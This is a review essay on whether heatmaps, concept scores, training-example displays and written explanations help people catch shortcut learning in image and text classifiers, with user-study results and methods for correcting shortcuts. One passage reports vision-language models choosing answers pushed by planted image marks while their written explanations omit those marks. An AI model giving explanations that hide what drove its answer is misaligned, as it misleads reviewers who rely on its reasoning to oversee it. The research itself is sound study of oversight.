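Concept scores help only if the reviewer tests for the right concept. For the bone-age task, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that matter for the diagnosis, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores revealed the tag and the stripes when they tested for those signals explicitly, but did not reveal the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand, they found no statistically significant difference between the scores of the faulty and normal models. This doesn't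 prove that the scores were the same, but it gives a reviewer little reason to suspect a shortcut.

One way around the problem is to have software propose the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones together. ACE can propose the tag only if it cuts the tag out as a separate segment, which it did in just 25% of the examples they tried. It didn't work for the stripes or the blur. An interface that builds its concepts from image segments, as ESCAPE does, would probably have similar trouble with a signal that has no clear outline.

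Influential training examples also depend on which image the reviewer chooses. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty model's list of influential examples contains more tagged images than a normal model's list would. But the reviewer has to start from a tagged X-ray and then notice what the listed images have in common. Concept scores, on the other hand, raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps and correctly indicated that the normal models were not using the planted signals.

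### How 200 people rated the models

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Some participants saw heatmaps, concept scores or influential training examples, while others saw only the model's predictions. The team told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend deploying the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

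| Display | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, told | Normal model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who hadn't heard about spurious signals, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. A manager who received several 3s might well deploy the model, since a 3 isn't a rejection. Even among people who knew what might be wrong, only concept scores lowered the median to 2.

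The ratings of the normal model make the results for heatmaps and concept scores look more favourable than the paper's summary suggests. In both groups, people who used these displays rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, which suggests that the displays gave some useful information even to those who weren't looking for a shortcut. Influential examples earned a 3 in all four conditions, so they seem to have made people cautious without helping them tell good models from bad.

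It also makes the success of concept scores less impressive. Telling people about possible signals lowered their median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 and of the normal model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed the same. The warning may have made people more suspicious of both models without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, since a small shift in the responses can move a median by a whole point and a large one can leave it unchanged.

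These ratings also call for caution because people in pilot studies reported by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A participant who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may therefore have noticed the tag and decided it didn't matter much for sorting photographs of dogs. To avoid this problem, Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which features the model used.

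The study's 240 participants judged a model that sorted pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks. The animals differed in leg position, but the researchers also made colour and block shape partly predictive. Each participant rated features as relevant or irrelevant to the model, so guessing that everything mattered would not have worked. The simplest display was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the model assigned them to one animal or the other. Participants rated the features more accurately with this grid than with automatically discovered concepts. Counterfactual pictures were about as good as the grid overall and better for some features.

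These shortcuts were weaker than the ones in the dog study. Changing the colour alone reversed only 7% of predictions, compared with 42% for the legs. The questions also made the task easier by naming the features to consider, and no such list exists for a real model. Still, the result supports using a sorted grid of pictures, which takes almost no work to make, as a minimum standard. An explanation that can't beat it probably isn't worth adding to the interface.

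Heatmaps have passed at least one human test. *Sanity* about that result requires some care, because it measured prediction and not detection.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people studied a classifier that had learned a biased way of telling huskies from wolves, then tried to predict its decisions on new images. They did significantly better with each of three heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, than with no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment, adds that uninformative heatmaps made people's predictions worse, so the benefit did not come merely from having something extra to look at. However, no heatmap method helped people understand a model's failures on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The husky result shows that people can learn how a biased model behaves when the bias is easy to see, but they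 could do this without deciding that the model was faulty.

### A signal that software can read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human reviewer with a second classifier to test whether explanations contain any information about a shortcut, even if a person cannot see it.

The planted signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the second classifier to identify which came from faulty models, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, which would be 50% for guessing.

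| Explanation | First set of shapes | Second set of shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All of these were better than guessing. On the second set of shapes, the classifier identified faulty models from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person might use to identify the faulty models.

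They also found a flaw in the older similarity measures. They made ideal artificial heatmaps, which marked the stripe for faulty models and the shape for sound ones, and compared them with heatmaps of pure noise. The cause-for-concern score was 0.99 or higher for both. The second classifier told them apart, with 82% accuracy on the ideal heatmaps and 51% on the noise. High similarity therefore doesn't prove that two sets of heatmaps are equally uninformative. This weakens the argument that Adebayo and colleagues based on that measure, but it doesn't affect their study of 200 people.

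The reply is less damaging than its subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", suggests. The classifier was trained on 70 faulty models that all had the same shortcut and were labelled as faulty. A reviewer facing an unknown shortcut has no such collection. Some of the classifier's success could also come from detecting which models had been trained on data containing the signal, rather than which models relied on it. Cardozo and colleagues describe training the non-faulty models on clean data, and Clark and colleagues found that networks trained on images without a watermark respond to it differently from networks trained on images with one.

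A team could still use this approach for shortcuts it already worries about, by planting hospital tags in many practice models and training a detector on the results. But a team that can list those shortcuts could test for each one directly.

### Letting the model choose the images

A more useful approach, published a year before the study by Adebayo and colleagues, does not rely on the reviewer to pick the right image. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) retrained the last layer of an image classifier, which combines internal features into a score for each class. In a standard ImageNet network, each class draws on 2,048 features, far too many for anyone to inspect, so they added a penalty on the number of features the layer used. Each class then needed only about 20 or 30 features, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

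The reviewer sees the images that activate each feature most strongly, so a feature for the hospital tag would bring up tagged X-rays even if the reviewer had never suspected the tag.

Wong and colleagues tried this with crowd workers. They chose 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature, for both the standard network and the reduced one, and showed the three images from each class that activated the feature most strongly. Five workers reviewed each set, said whether the images had a pattern in common, described any pattern they found, and marked it as part of the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues counted patterns in the surroundings as spurious. Workers identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the reduced network, though they judged a smaller share of those patterns to be spurious.

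Some of the findings were clearly real. Workers had linked "water" to the snorkel class and "chainlink fence" to the ballplayer class, and the researchers could consistently make the reduced network classify other photographs as snorkels or ballplayers by editing in water or a fence. In a separate task, workers judged whether the pattern behind an error was present in misclassified images. They said yes for 71% of the images, but for only 17% when the researchers substituted a random pattern, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever the display showed.

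The same method also revealed an unexpected shortcut in a model that detects toxic comments. Developers had retrained the model because the original treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. The retrained model's most important features showed that it now treated those words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments made the reduced version call 74% of them non-toxic, and the unreduced version 62%. The explanation exposed a shortcut that the developers thought they had removed, but the researchers found it themselves, and identity words were already under suspicion.

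The crowd workers had a much easier job than the people who rated dog classifiers. Software had already chosen the feature and the images, and the workers only had to describe a pattern, not decide whether the whole model was safe to use. Nobody had planted the shortcuts, so the number the workers missed is unknown. The study also had no model known to be free of shortcuts, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. Defining "spurious" as "in the surroundings" would also miss a stripe across the object itself. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a visible pattern when a good display shows it to them, but they might still fail to find one on their own.

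### Newer displays and newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full comparison, in which people who had not been told about the shortcut reviewed both a model with a planted shortcut and a sound one. The newer experiments cover parts of it and give little reason to think the 2022 result has been overturned.

In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) left the reviewer fewer choices than Wong and colleagues did. Their system generates images that a classifier assigns strongly to a class, has a language model caption 50 of them, and turns the captions into a written report on the classifier's likely biases. They tested it on two classifiers that sorted faces into two age groups. One was trained on data with too many men in one group and too many women in the other, and the second on balanced data.

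Human participants rated the reports for the biased classifier at 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the two age groups, and those for the balanced classifier at 3.89 and 3.88. These ratings are high, but the participants already knew about the biases in the data and were judging whether a report was clear and matched what they had been told. The study therefore can't show whether the same report would have alerted someone who had not thought about gender.

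With text, people can read every highlighted word and still not know why it matters. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw the words that a classifier used to identify fake reviews. When they couldn't make sense of a word such as "Chicago", they either ignored it or made up a reason that had nothing to do with the model. Language-model descriptions of the broader patterns behind the words helped more, and eight participants began to reason about patterns instead of single words. But people tended to accept the descriptions that agreed with their own ideas about fake reviews. That would be a problem for an unsuspected shortcut, because it doesn't match what the reviewer expects.

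Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also explain their answers in writing. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those explanations mention a misleading cue. The researchers added marks to the image, a written hint, or both, all pointing to a wrong answer. These cues were in the question rather than the training data, so they aren't shortcuts in the strict sense. No human reviewers took part, but the experiment does show what information the explanations would have given them.

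One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctly answered 50 questions about coloured shapes without any cues. When the marks on the image endorsed a wrong answer, it chose that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. The newer Qwen3.5-9B chose the endorsed answer on eight of its own set of 48 questions, and two of those explanations left out the marks. How much a reviewer can learn from written reasoning therefore depends heavily on the model.

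When Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the written hint as well as the marks, it got 49 of the 50 questions wrong. Only six of its 49 explanations for those answers mentioned neither cue, but this apparent large gain in openness came mostly from the written hint, which was the only cue mentioned in 35 of them. Just eight mentioned the marks. A reviewer who read the 35 explanations that mentioned only the hint would have found a believable reason for each mistake and had little cause to look for a second one in the image.

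## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs that come with a convincing display

People who know a subject well can still accept a wrong answer when it comes with a good display. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) describe experts accepting wrong answers from LinkQ, a system designed to help people catch a language model's mistakes.

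LinkQ answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as a network of links, such as the link between a film and its director. The user types a question, a language model writes a database query, and LinkQ draws the query as a diagram before the user runs it. A second diagram shows which stage the system has reached, and a table gives plain names for the codes in the query. Warning icons mark the text that the language model wrote.

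LinkQ answered 93 of 120 test questions correctly, compared with 33 for GPT-4 on its own, so accepting LinkQ's answers was usually the right choice. Li and colleagues then gave 14 practitioners a set of questions that included some LinkQ tended to get wrong. They warned everyone that the system would make mistakes and demonstrated one. Eight of the 14 rated themselves experts on knowledge graphs.

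The experts studied the query diagram carefully. If it matched the query they had in mind, they generally believed the answer, even when it was wrong. One was certain, before running the query, that the answer would be correct. People with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at the query, and four of the 14 participants accepted answers without checking further.

Some participants also invented reasons why a wrong answer might be right. LinkQ listed *Gladiator* as the winner of the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2023. One participant remembered it as an old film but suggested that the award might have gone to the recent sequel. When LinkQ wrongly returned no security flaws linked to Google Chrome, another participant reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably didn't have any.

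The errors in the LinkQ study were wrong answers rather than shortcuts. The study also had no group that used LinkQ without the visualizations, so it can't show that the displays caused the over-trust. People might have accepted just as many wrong answers from a plain chat window. Li and colleagues mainly suspect the progress diagram, which participants liked best and which seemed to persuade them that the model was doing each step properly. That's plausible because the diagram would look much the same whether the query was right or wrong. Experiments with comparison groups give better evidence of whether displays cause over-trust.

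### Taking an explanation as a sign of competence

People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, adding an explanation should make them accept more outputs, both right and wrong. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this pattern in 2021. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found something similar in their own experiment, published in November 2026.

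In the study, 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. The only advice one group received was the model's overall verdict. A second group also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. A third group saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

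| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

The last column shows d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people told wrong advice from correct advice, calculated from the published percentages. A hit means rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice. The differences in d′ are well within what chance would produce in groups of 60. People with the fuller displays made better decisions mainly because they accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. They would have done even better, at about 75%, by accepting all of it. If the system had been less reliable than its users,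 accepting more of its advice could have made their decisions worse.

The evidence that people missed more errors is stronger for the separate verdicts than for the explanations. Across the groups, adding the verdicts lowered how often people rejected wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). Adding explanations lowered it from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

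When the separate verdicts agreed, people who saw them rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among people who didn't. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. The advice was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was no reason for extra confidence. Nobody told the participants whether their decisions were right, so they had no chance to learn this.

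All the verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake whether it worked from the photographs or the specifications. A reviewer of the hospital's tag classifier could be misled in a similar way if a heatmap and a concept score both seemed to show that the classifier used the lungs. The reviewer might treat the two displays as independent confirmation, although both would depend on the same internal features.

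A tool's reputation can also reassure people. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular explanation tools. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully understand the values on the charts but assumed the designers had a reason for showing them.

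### Misreading the chart

The data in the study by Kaur and colleagues contained a shortcut. Their model used US census data from 1994 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. To imitate a common way of filling in missing values, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the dataset.

Suppose, for example, that the data covers 10,000 people, 2,500 of them high earners, and that 75 of the 250 people aged 38 are high earners (30%). Changing the age of another 250 high earners to 38 would raise that to 325 out of 500 (65%). A model trained on the altered data would learn that the chance of a high income jumps at 38 and drops again at 39. This pattern would predict the label well in training but have nothing to do with how people earn money.

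Six participants used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = f(age) + g(education) + h(hours worked) + …

The tool draws each contribution as a curve, so the jump at 38 appears as a spike. The other five participants used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features and can plot the credit given to age against age.

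Kaur and colleagues asked all 11 participants about the relationship between age and income, but only four identified the problem, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted. With so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Still, the participants worked with machine learning, the evidence was on the screen, and the question pointed them to it. On average, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

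One participant noticed that age 38 had the largest positive effect and couldn't say why, but added that "the explanation clearly shows it". The participant seems to have read the chart as evidence about income, when it only showed what the model had learned. Such a strange pattern should have raised doubts about the model or its data. The study had no group working without explanation tools, so it doesn't show whether the charts made people less suspicious.

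How well people read the charts also depends on the tool. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that respondents answered questions about the charts more accurately with the additive model than with SHAP. They also felt more confident with the additive model and found the task less demanding. But few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though everyone had access to a tutorial.

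Reviewers who read a model correctly may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants used models that behaved identically but differed in how many features they had and whether people could see inside them. People shown a transparent model with few features were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting sizeable mistakes.

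This weakens the case for judging explanations by how well people can predict a model, as the husky-and-wolf experiment did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tentatively attribute the result to information overload. Mishra and colleagues say instead that people concentrated on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the case in front of them. If overload is the cause, a simpler display should help. But if people get absorbed in the model's reasoning, even a simple display could distract them from an obvious problem in the image.

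### Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap that highlights the lungs is plausible, but it isn't faithful if the model used the hospital tag. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence.

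Kaur and colleagues tested this in their survey by showing 97 of the 197 respondents charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Although these charts no longer described the model, the people who saw them were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as the people who saw the correct charts. One respondent with a scrambled chart said it made sense that college education, a full-time job, marriage and race together indicated a high income.

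Respondents who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model itself was reasonable. But the groups showed no significant difference in how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or in how often they voiced suspicions. About two-thirds of all respondents gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

Deployment ratings are an imprecise measure of what reviewers think of a model, since people in the earlier pilot studies approved models they knew were biased. Some of Kaur and colleagues' respondents also based their ratings on the model's performance figures and their own experience, and hardly used the charts. The survey is therefore better evidence that people accept unfaithful explanations than that those explanations persuade them to deploy a bad model.

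The LinkQ experts, by contrast, saw a faithful diagram of the query that LinkQ was about to run, but they took a sensible-looking query as proof of a correct answer. Making explanations more faithful would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explaining opaque models after training is paradoxical. If a simpler model built to explain the original matched it completely, they say, the original would already be understandable and would need no explanation. If it doesn't match completely, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it's faithful. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

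This argument seems too strong for finding shortcuts, because even a rough heatmap can give the reviewer a suspicion to test. Verifying outputs can also miss shortcuts, since the tag classifier would do well at the hospital where it learned its shortcut.

### The cost of checking

People may also accept wrong outputs because checking them is too much work. In that case, an explanation could reduce over-reliance by making the check easier. *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) describes an experiment by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) that supports this. Participants solved mazes with help from an AI system, and explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were made larger and therefore harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that explanations help when they make checking an answer less work than doing the task alone.

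A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the cost of accepting a wrong output, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth making when:

p × L > c

Suppose one output in ten is wrong, and accepting a wrong one causes an hour of extra work. Checking an output then saves at most 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average. If the check takes 15 minutes, a sensible reviewer will skip it. An explanation that cuts the check to three minutes makes it worthwhile.

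But explanations can also affect p, or at least people's estimate of it. If a polished explanation persuades someone that only one output in 50 is wrong, checking seems worth just 1.2 minutes, so they will skip even the three-minute check. The same explanation could make checking easier but also seem unnecessary, which may be one reason experiments disagree.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found signs that people check the evidence less when they see an explanation. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could always open two documents containing the evidence with one click. Among people who saw only the verdict and the system's stated certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who also saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw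 an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

The people who opened fewer documents weren't noticeably worse at judging the verdicts. Participants used 39% of the wrong verdicts when shown an explanation of the verdict, 32% when shown an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when shown neither. They used 76%, 71% and 73% of the correct verdicts, respectively. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones, was close to 1.0 in all three. The explanations may have summarised the evidence well enough to replace some of the reading.

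That result is probably optimistic. Warren and colleagues edited the explanations to work as intended, and the documents were short and easy to open. A reviewer who stops looking at the original material could lose more when the explanation leaves something out. In the hospital example, the tag is visible on the scans, but a written account of the diagnosis might cover only the lungs.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports more encouraging results from testing links between a chatbot's claims about a dataset and the analysis steps behind them. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the links than with no explanation. In another, they appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. A useful explanation should have both effects, but the ratings measured what people thought of the claims, and people don't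 always act on what they think.

### Following suggestions in visual analytics

Ha and colleagues studied reliance in a setting closer to a steering interface. Participants had up to ten minutes to search a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city. After a participant tagged three posts, the system began suggesting ten more at a time, which the participant could ignore. Some participants saw the suggestions as plain dots, while others saw the system's confidence, the most influential word in each post, or both.

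The analysis included 392 people, 85 of whom worked without suggestions. Those who received suggestions found more relevant posts. The extra information about the suggestions made no measurable difference to how often people used them, how often they accepted irrelevant ones, or how much they said they trusted the system. About 71% said they had trusted its suggestions.

One reason may be that checking was already easy. Participants only had to point at a dot to read the post, so a keyword or a percentage saved them very little effort. This fits the condition that Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed. But each combination of display and difficulty had only about 38 participants, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

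Ha and colleagues also compared an easy version of the task, in which about 36% of posts were relevant, with a hard version, in which 9% were. People used the suggestions more often in the hard version (57% of the time, compared with 50%), even though the suggestions were less accurate there. The share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant also rose, from 1.45% to 2.97%.

Ha and colleagues interpret this as more over-reliance on harder tasks. But their measure would rise even if people were equally careful in both versions, because the hard version had more bad suggestions to accept. An error rate of 3% is also low, which suggests that most people read the posts before tagging them.

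Trust ratings were a poor predictor of how much people used the suggestions. People who reported more trust tended to use more suggestions, but the correlations were only 0.31 in the easy version and 0.25 in the hard one. People also reported slightly less trust in the hard version, even though they used the suggestions more, perhaps because finding posts without them was harder.

### Correct answers that give no reason to check

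Shortcuts make a model's output much harder to check. If an explanation traces a route through a maze, a person can follow the line to see whether it reaches the exit, and they only need the answer to be correct. A reviewer looking for shortcuts also needs to know whether the model reached the correct answer for a good reason.

A doctor who compared the tag classifier's "diseased" outputs with follow-up tests would confirm about 95% of them. These confirmations would give the doctor good reason to check fewer outputs in future, but they would not reveal that the classifier relies on the tag.

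A sample of all the hospital's scans wouldn't help much either. If a reviewer checked 20 at random, the classifier would have about a one-in-five chance of getting them all right (0.925²⁰ ≈ 0.21). Otherwise the reviewer would usually find one or two mistakes, and could easily attribute them to difficult cases.

In the calculation above, p is the chance that a particular output is wrong. Checking the diagnosis has no benefit when the output is correct but depends on the tag. Checking the reason does have a benefit, but it comes later, when a clinic without tags starts using the model. A reviewer who sensibly decided, output by output, whether a check was worth the effort could therefore skip every check that would have exposed the shortcut.

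To change this, an interface would have to make it easier to test the reason for the diagnosis, not just to confirm the diagnosis. It could, for example, let the reviewer erase the tag and run the model again. That test would be just as informative on a correct output as on a wrong one. But the reviewer would still need some cause to suspect the tag, and the maze result doesn't show that easier checks provide one.

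### From raising trust to supporting scepticism

Some visualization researchers now question whether displays should be designed to increase trust. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, a research agenda from a visualization seminar, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (October 2026) argue that work on explaining AI models set out to raise trust, partly because researchers assumed that people would be critical and slow to adopt the technology. They now see attitudes ranging from avoidance to almost blind trust, and want the field to support scepticism as well.

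The clinical examples from Marai and colleagues are their own observations, not experiments. In 2025, one group saw clinicians trust a model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to treatment, including in cases where the group knew some predictions were wrong. Another group saw physicians trust a tool that outlines the colon in medical images, although its developers had tested it on only three imaging machines. Marai and colleagues don't say how many clinicians they observed or whether any patient's treatment changed.

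Some of their other examples are weaker evidence of over-reliance. For instance, clinicians around the world use one of the group's cancer tools, and the group's own clinicians attribute users' trust in it to its validation on large datasets from several international centres. That is a fairly good reason to trust a tool, although it can still fail on patients unlike those in the data.

A gallery of similar patients explained how the treatment model reached its predictions. The people who had helped build the system loved the gallery, but the wider group of users neither used it nor saw its value. Marai and colleagues conclude that people who already trust a model won't start investigating it on their own. The team wants displays that reveal a model's limits unprompted, including signs that it may be exploiting spurious patterns. Such displays still need testing.

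The agenda assumes that model builders and early adopters are motivated to explore how a model works. They may be, but motivated people aren't necessarily sceptical of what they find. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study overlooked the spike at 38, and the LinkQ experts became more confident after studying the query diagram.

More scepticism can also lead people to reject correct advice. In the used-car experiment, people rejected correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on only 9.7%. They were already overruling the system too often, so a display that made them more suspicious of all its advice would probably have lowered their scores.

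## How a reviewer's correction changes the model, and what it can leave in place

To remove a shortcut, the reviewer has to mark the parts of the input that shouldn't matter, and the training program has to turn that judgement into a change in the model. Explanatory interactive learning mainly does this either by penalising the model for being sensitive to the marked parts or by adding training examples in which those parts vary while the label stays the same.

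### Penalising the wrong reasons

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term that grows when the model responds to something a person has marked as irrelevant:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A(n,d) × g(n,d)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

g(n,d) = ∂/∂x(n,d) of Σₖ log ŷ(n,k)

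- n is a training example, k is a class, and d is one part of the input, such as a pixel.
- y(n,k) is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷ(n,k) is the probability that the model gives to that class.
- x(n,d) is the value of input d in example n.
- A(n,d) is the reviewer's correction: 1 if input d shouldn't matter in example n, and 0 otherwise.
- g(n,d) is a gradient. It measures how fast the log-probabilities, added up over the classes, change when the input changes slightly.
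- θᵢ are the model's parameters, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, the second penalises wrong reasons, and the third keeps the parameters small.

Suppose a model has only two inputs, a lung shadow and a tag, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and gives a probability of disease p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). With two classes, the gradient for the tag is the tag's weight × (1 − 2p). The table compares two such models on a diseased scan that has both the shadow and the tag. The reviewer has marked the tag as irrelevant.

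| Model | Lung weight | Tag weight | p | Wrong-answer term | Wrong-reason term (λ₁ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly uses the tag | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.56 |
| Mostly uses the lungs | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.03 |

Both models give the same probability, so the label can't separate them, and their weights are equally large overall. Only the second term differs, and it strongly favours the model that uses the lungs. But when p = 0.5, the factor (1 − 2p) is zero, so a scan the model is completely unsure about adds nothing to the penalty, however large the tag's weight.

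Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without correction, the network correctly classified 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images, compared with 96% when it learned from digits without patches. They report that the penalty overcame the problem once the patches were marked.

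### Varying the part that shouldn't matter

Teso and Kersting call their version CAIPI. If the reviewer marks three parts of an example and the program makes five altered copies for each, one correction produces 15 new examples. Because CAIPI changes only the training data, it works with any kind of model.

In a simple additive model like the one above, two copies that differ only in the tag should get the same score. This is possible only if the tag's weight is zero, so the copies push the weight toward zero.

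However, the copies have to vary the tag in both classes. Suppose a reviewer of the hospital's tag classifier marks the tag on all 450 tagged scans of sick patients, and the program adds an untagged copy of each. The untagged scans are now split almost evenly, with 500 diseased and 475 healthy, so the model needs the lungs to classify them. But 450 of the 475 tagged scans are still diseased, so the model can still use a tag as a sign of disease and use the lungs only when there is no tag. Breaking the link would also require tagged copies of healthy scans, the kind of balance that DASH aims for with generated images. The reviewer would have to prompt those copies by objecting to an explanation that highlights an empty corner.

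Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey patch. A network trained without corrections was right on 48% of test images, in which the patch's shade was random. Adding one altered copy of every training image raised this to 82%. Training with the penalty from Ross and colleagues gave 85%, and CAIPI exceeded that when it added more copies. These are large improvements, but a program supplied the corrections and marked every patch perfectly.

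Even perfect corrections can fail if the model isn't suited to them. In another of their experiments, two rules fitted the training data equally well, and the simulated reviewer's corrections favoured the intended one. A classifier that tended to spread its weight over many features hardly changed, because it could satisfy the corrections while still using both rules. A classifier that tended to use only a few features moved clearly towards the intended rule.

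### A comparison on photographs of people

Planted patches are easy to mark and to separate from the object. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, and a combination of them, on the messier task of classifying people in photographs as male or female. Classifiers often do this partly from clothing or nearby objects. The study used 1,830 photographs from COCO, a public image collection, that each show one person. The first author labelled half of them male and half female.

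A program, rather than a human reviewer, gave the feedback during training. It used the masks of people that come with COCO and treated everything outside them as irrelevant. In each round it corrected five images, chosen from those the model was unsure about or those it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. CAIPI made one, three or five copies of each corrected image with altered background colours and tones.

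They measured bias mainly from heatmaps. One measure was the share of the heatmap's total weight that fell on the background. Another was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the highlighted region and the person, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives some of the results, using Grad-CAM heatmaps for the corrected models.

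| Correction | Weight on background | Dice score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 | 0.32 | 74.6% |
| CAIPI, unsure images, one copy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 75.4% |
| CAIPI, confident images, five copies | 0.58 | 0.50 | 66.1% |
| Penalty, confident images | 0.67 | 0.33 | 71.1% |
| Both, confident images, one copy | 0.51 | 0.49 | 73.3% |

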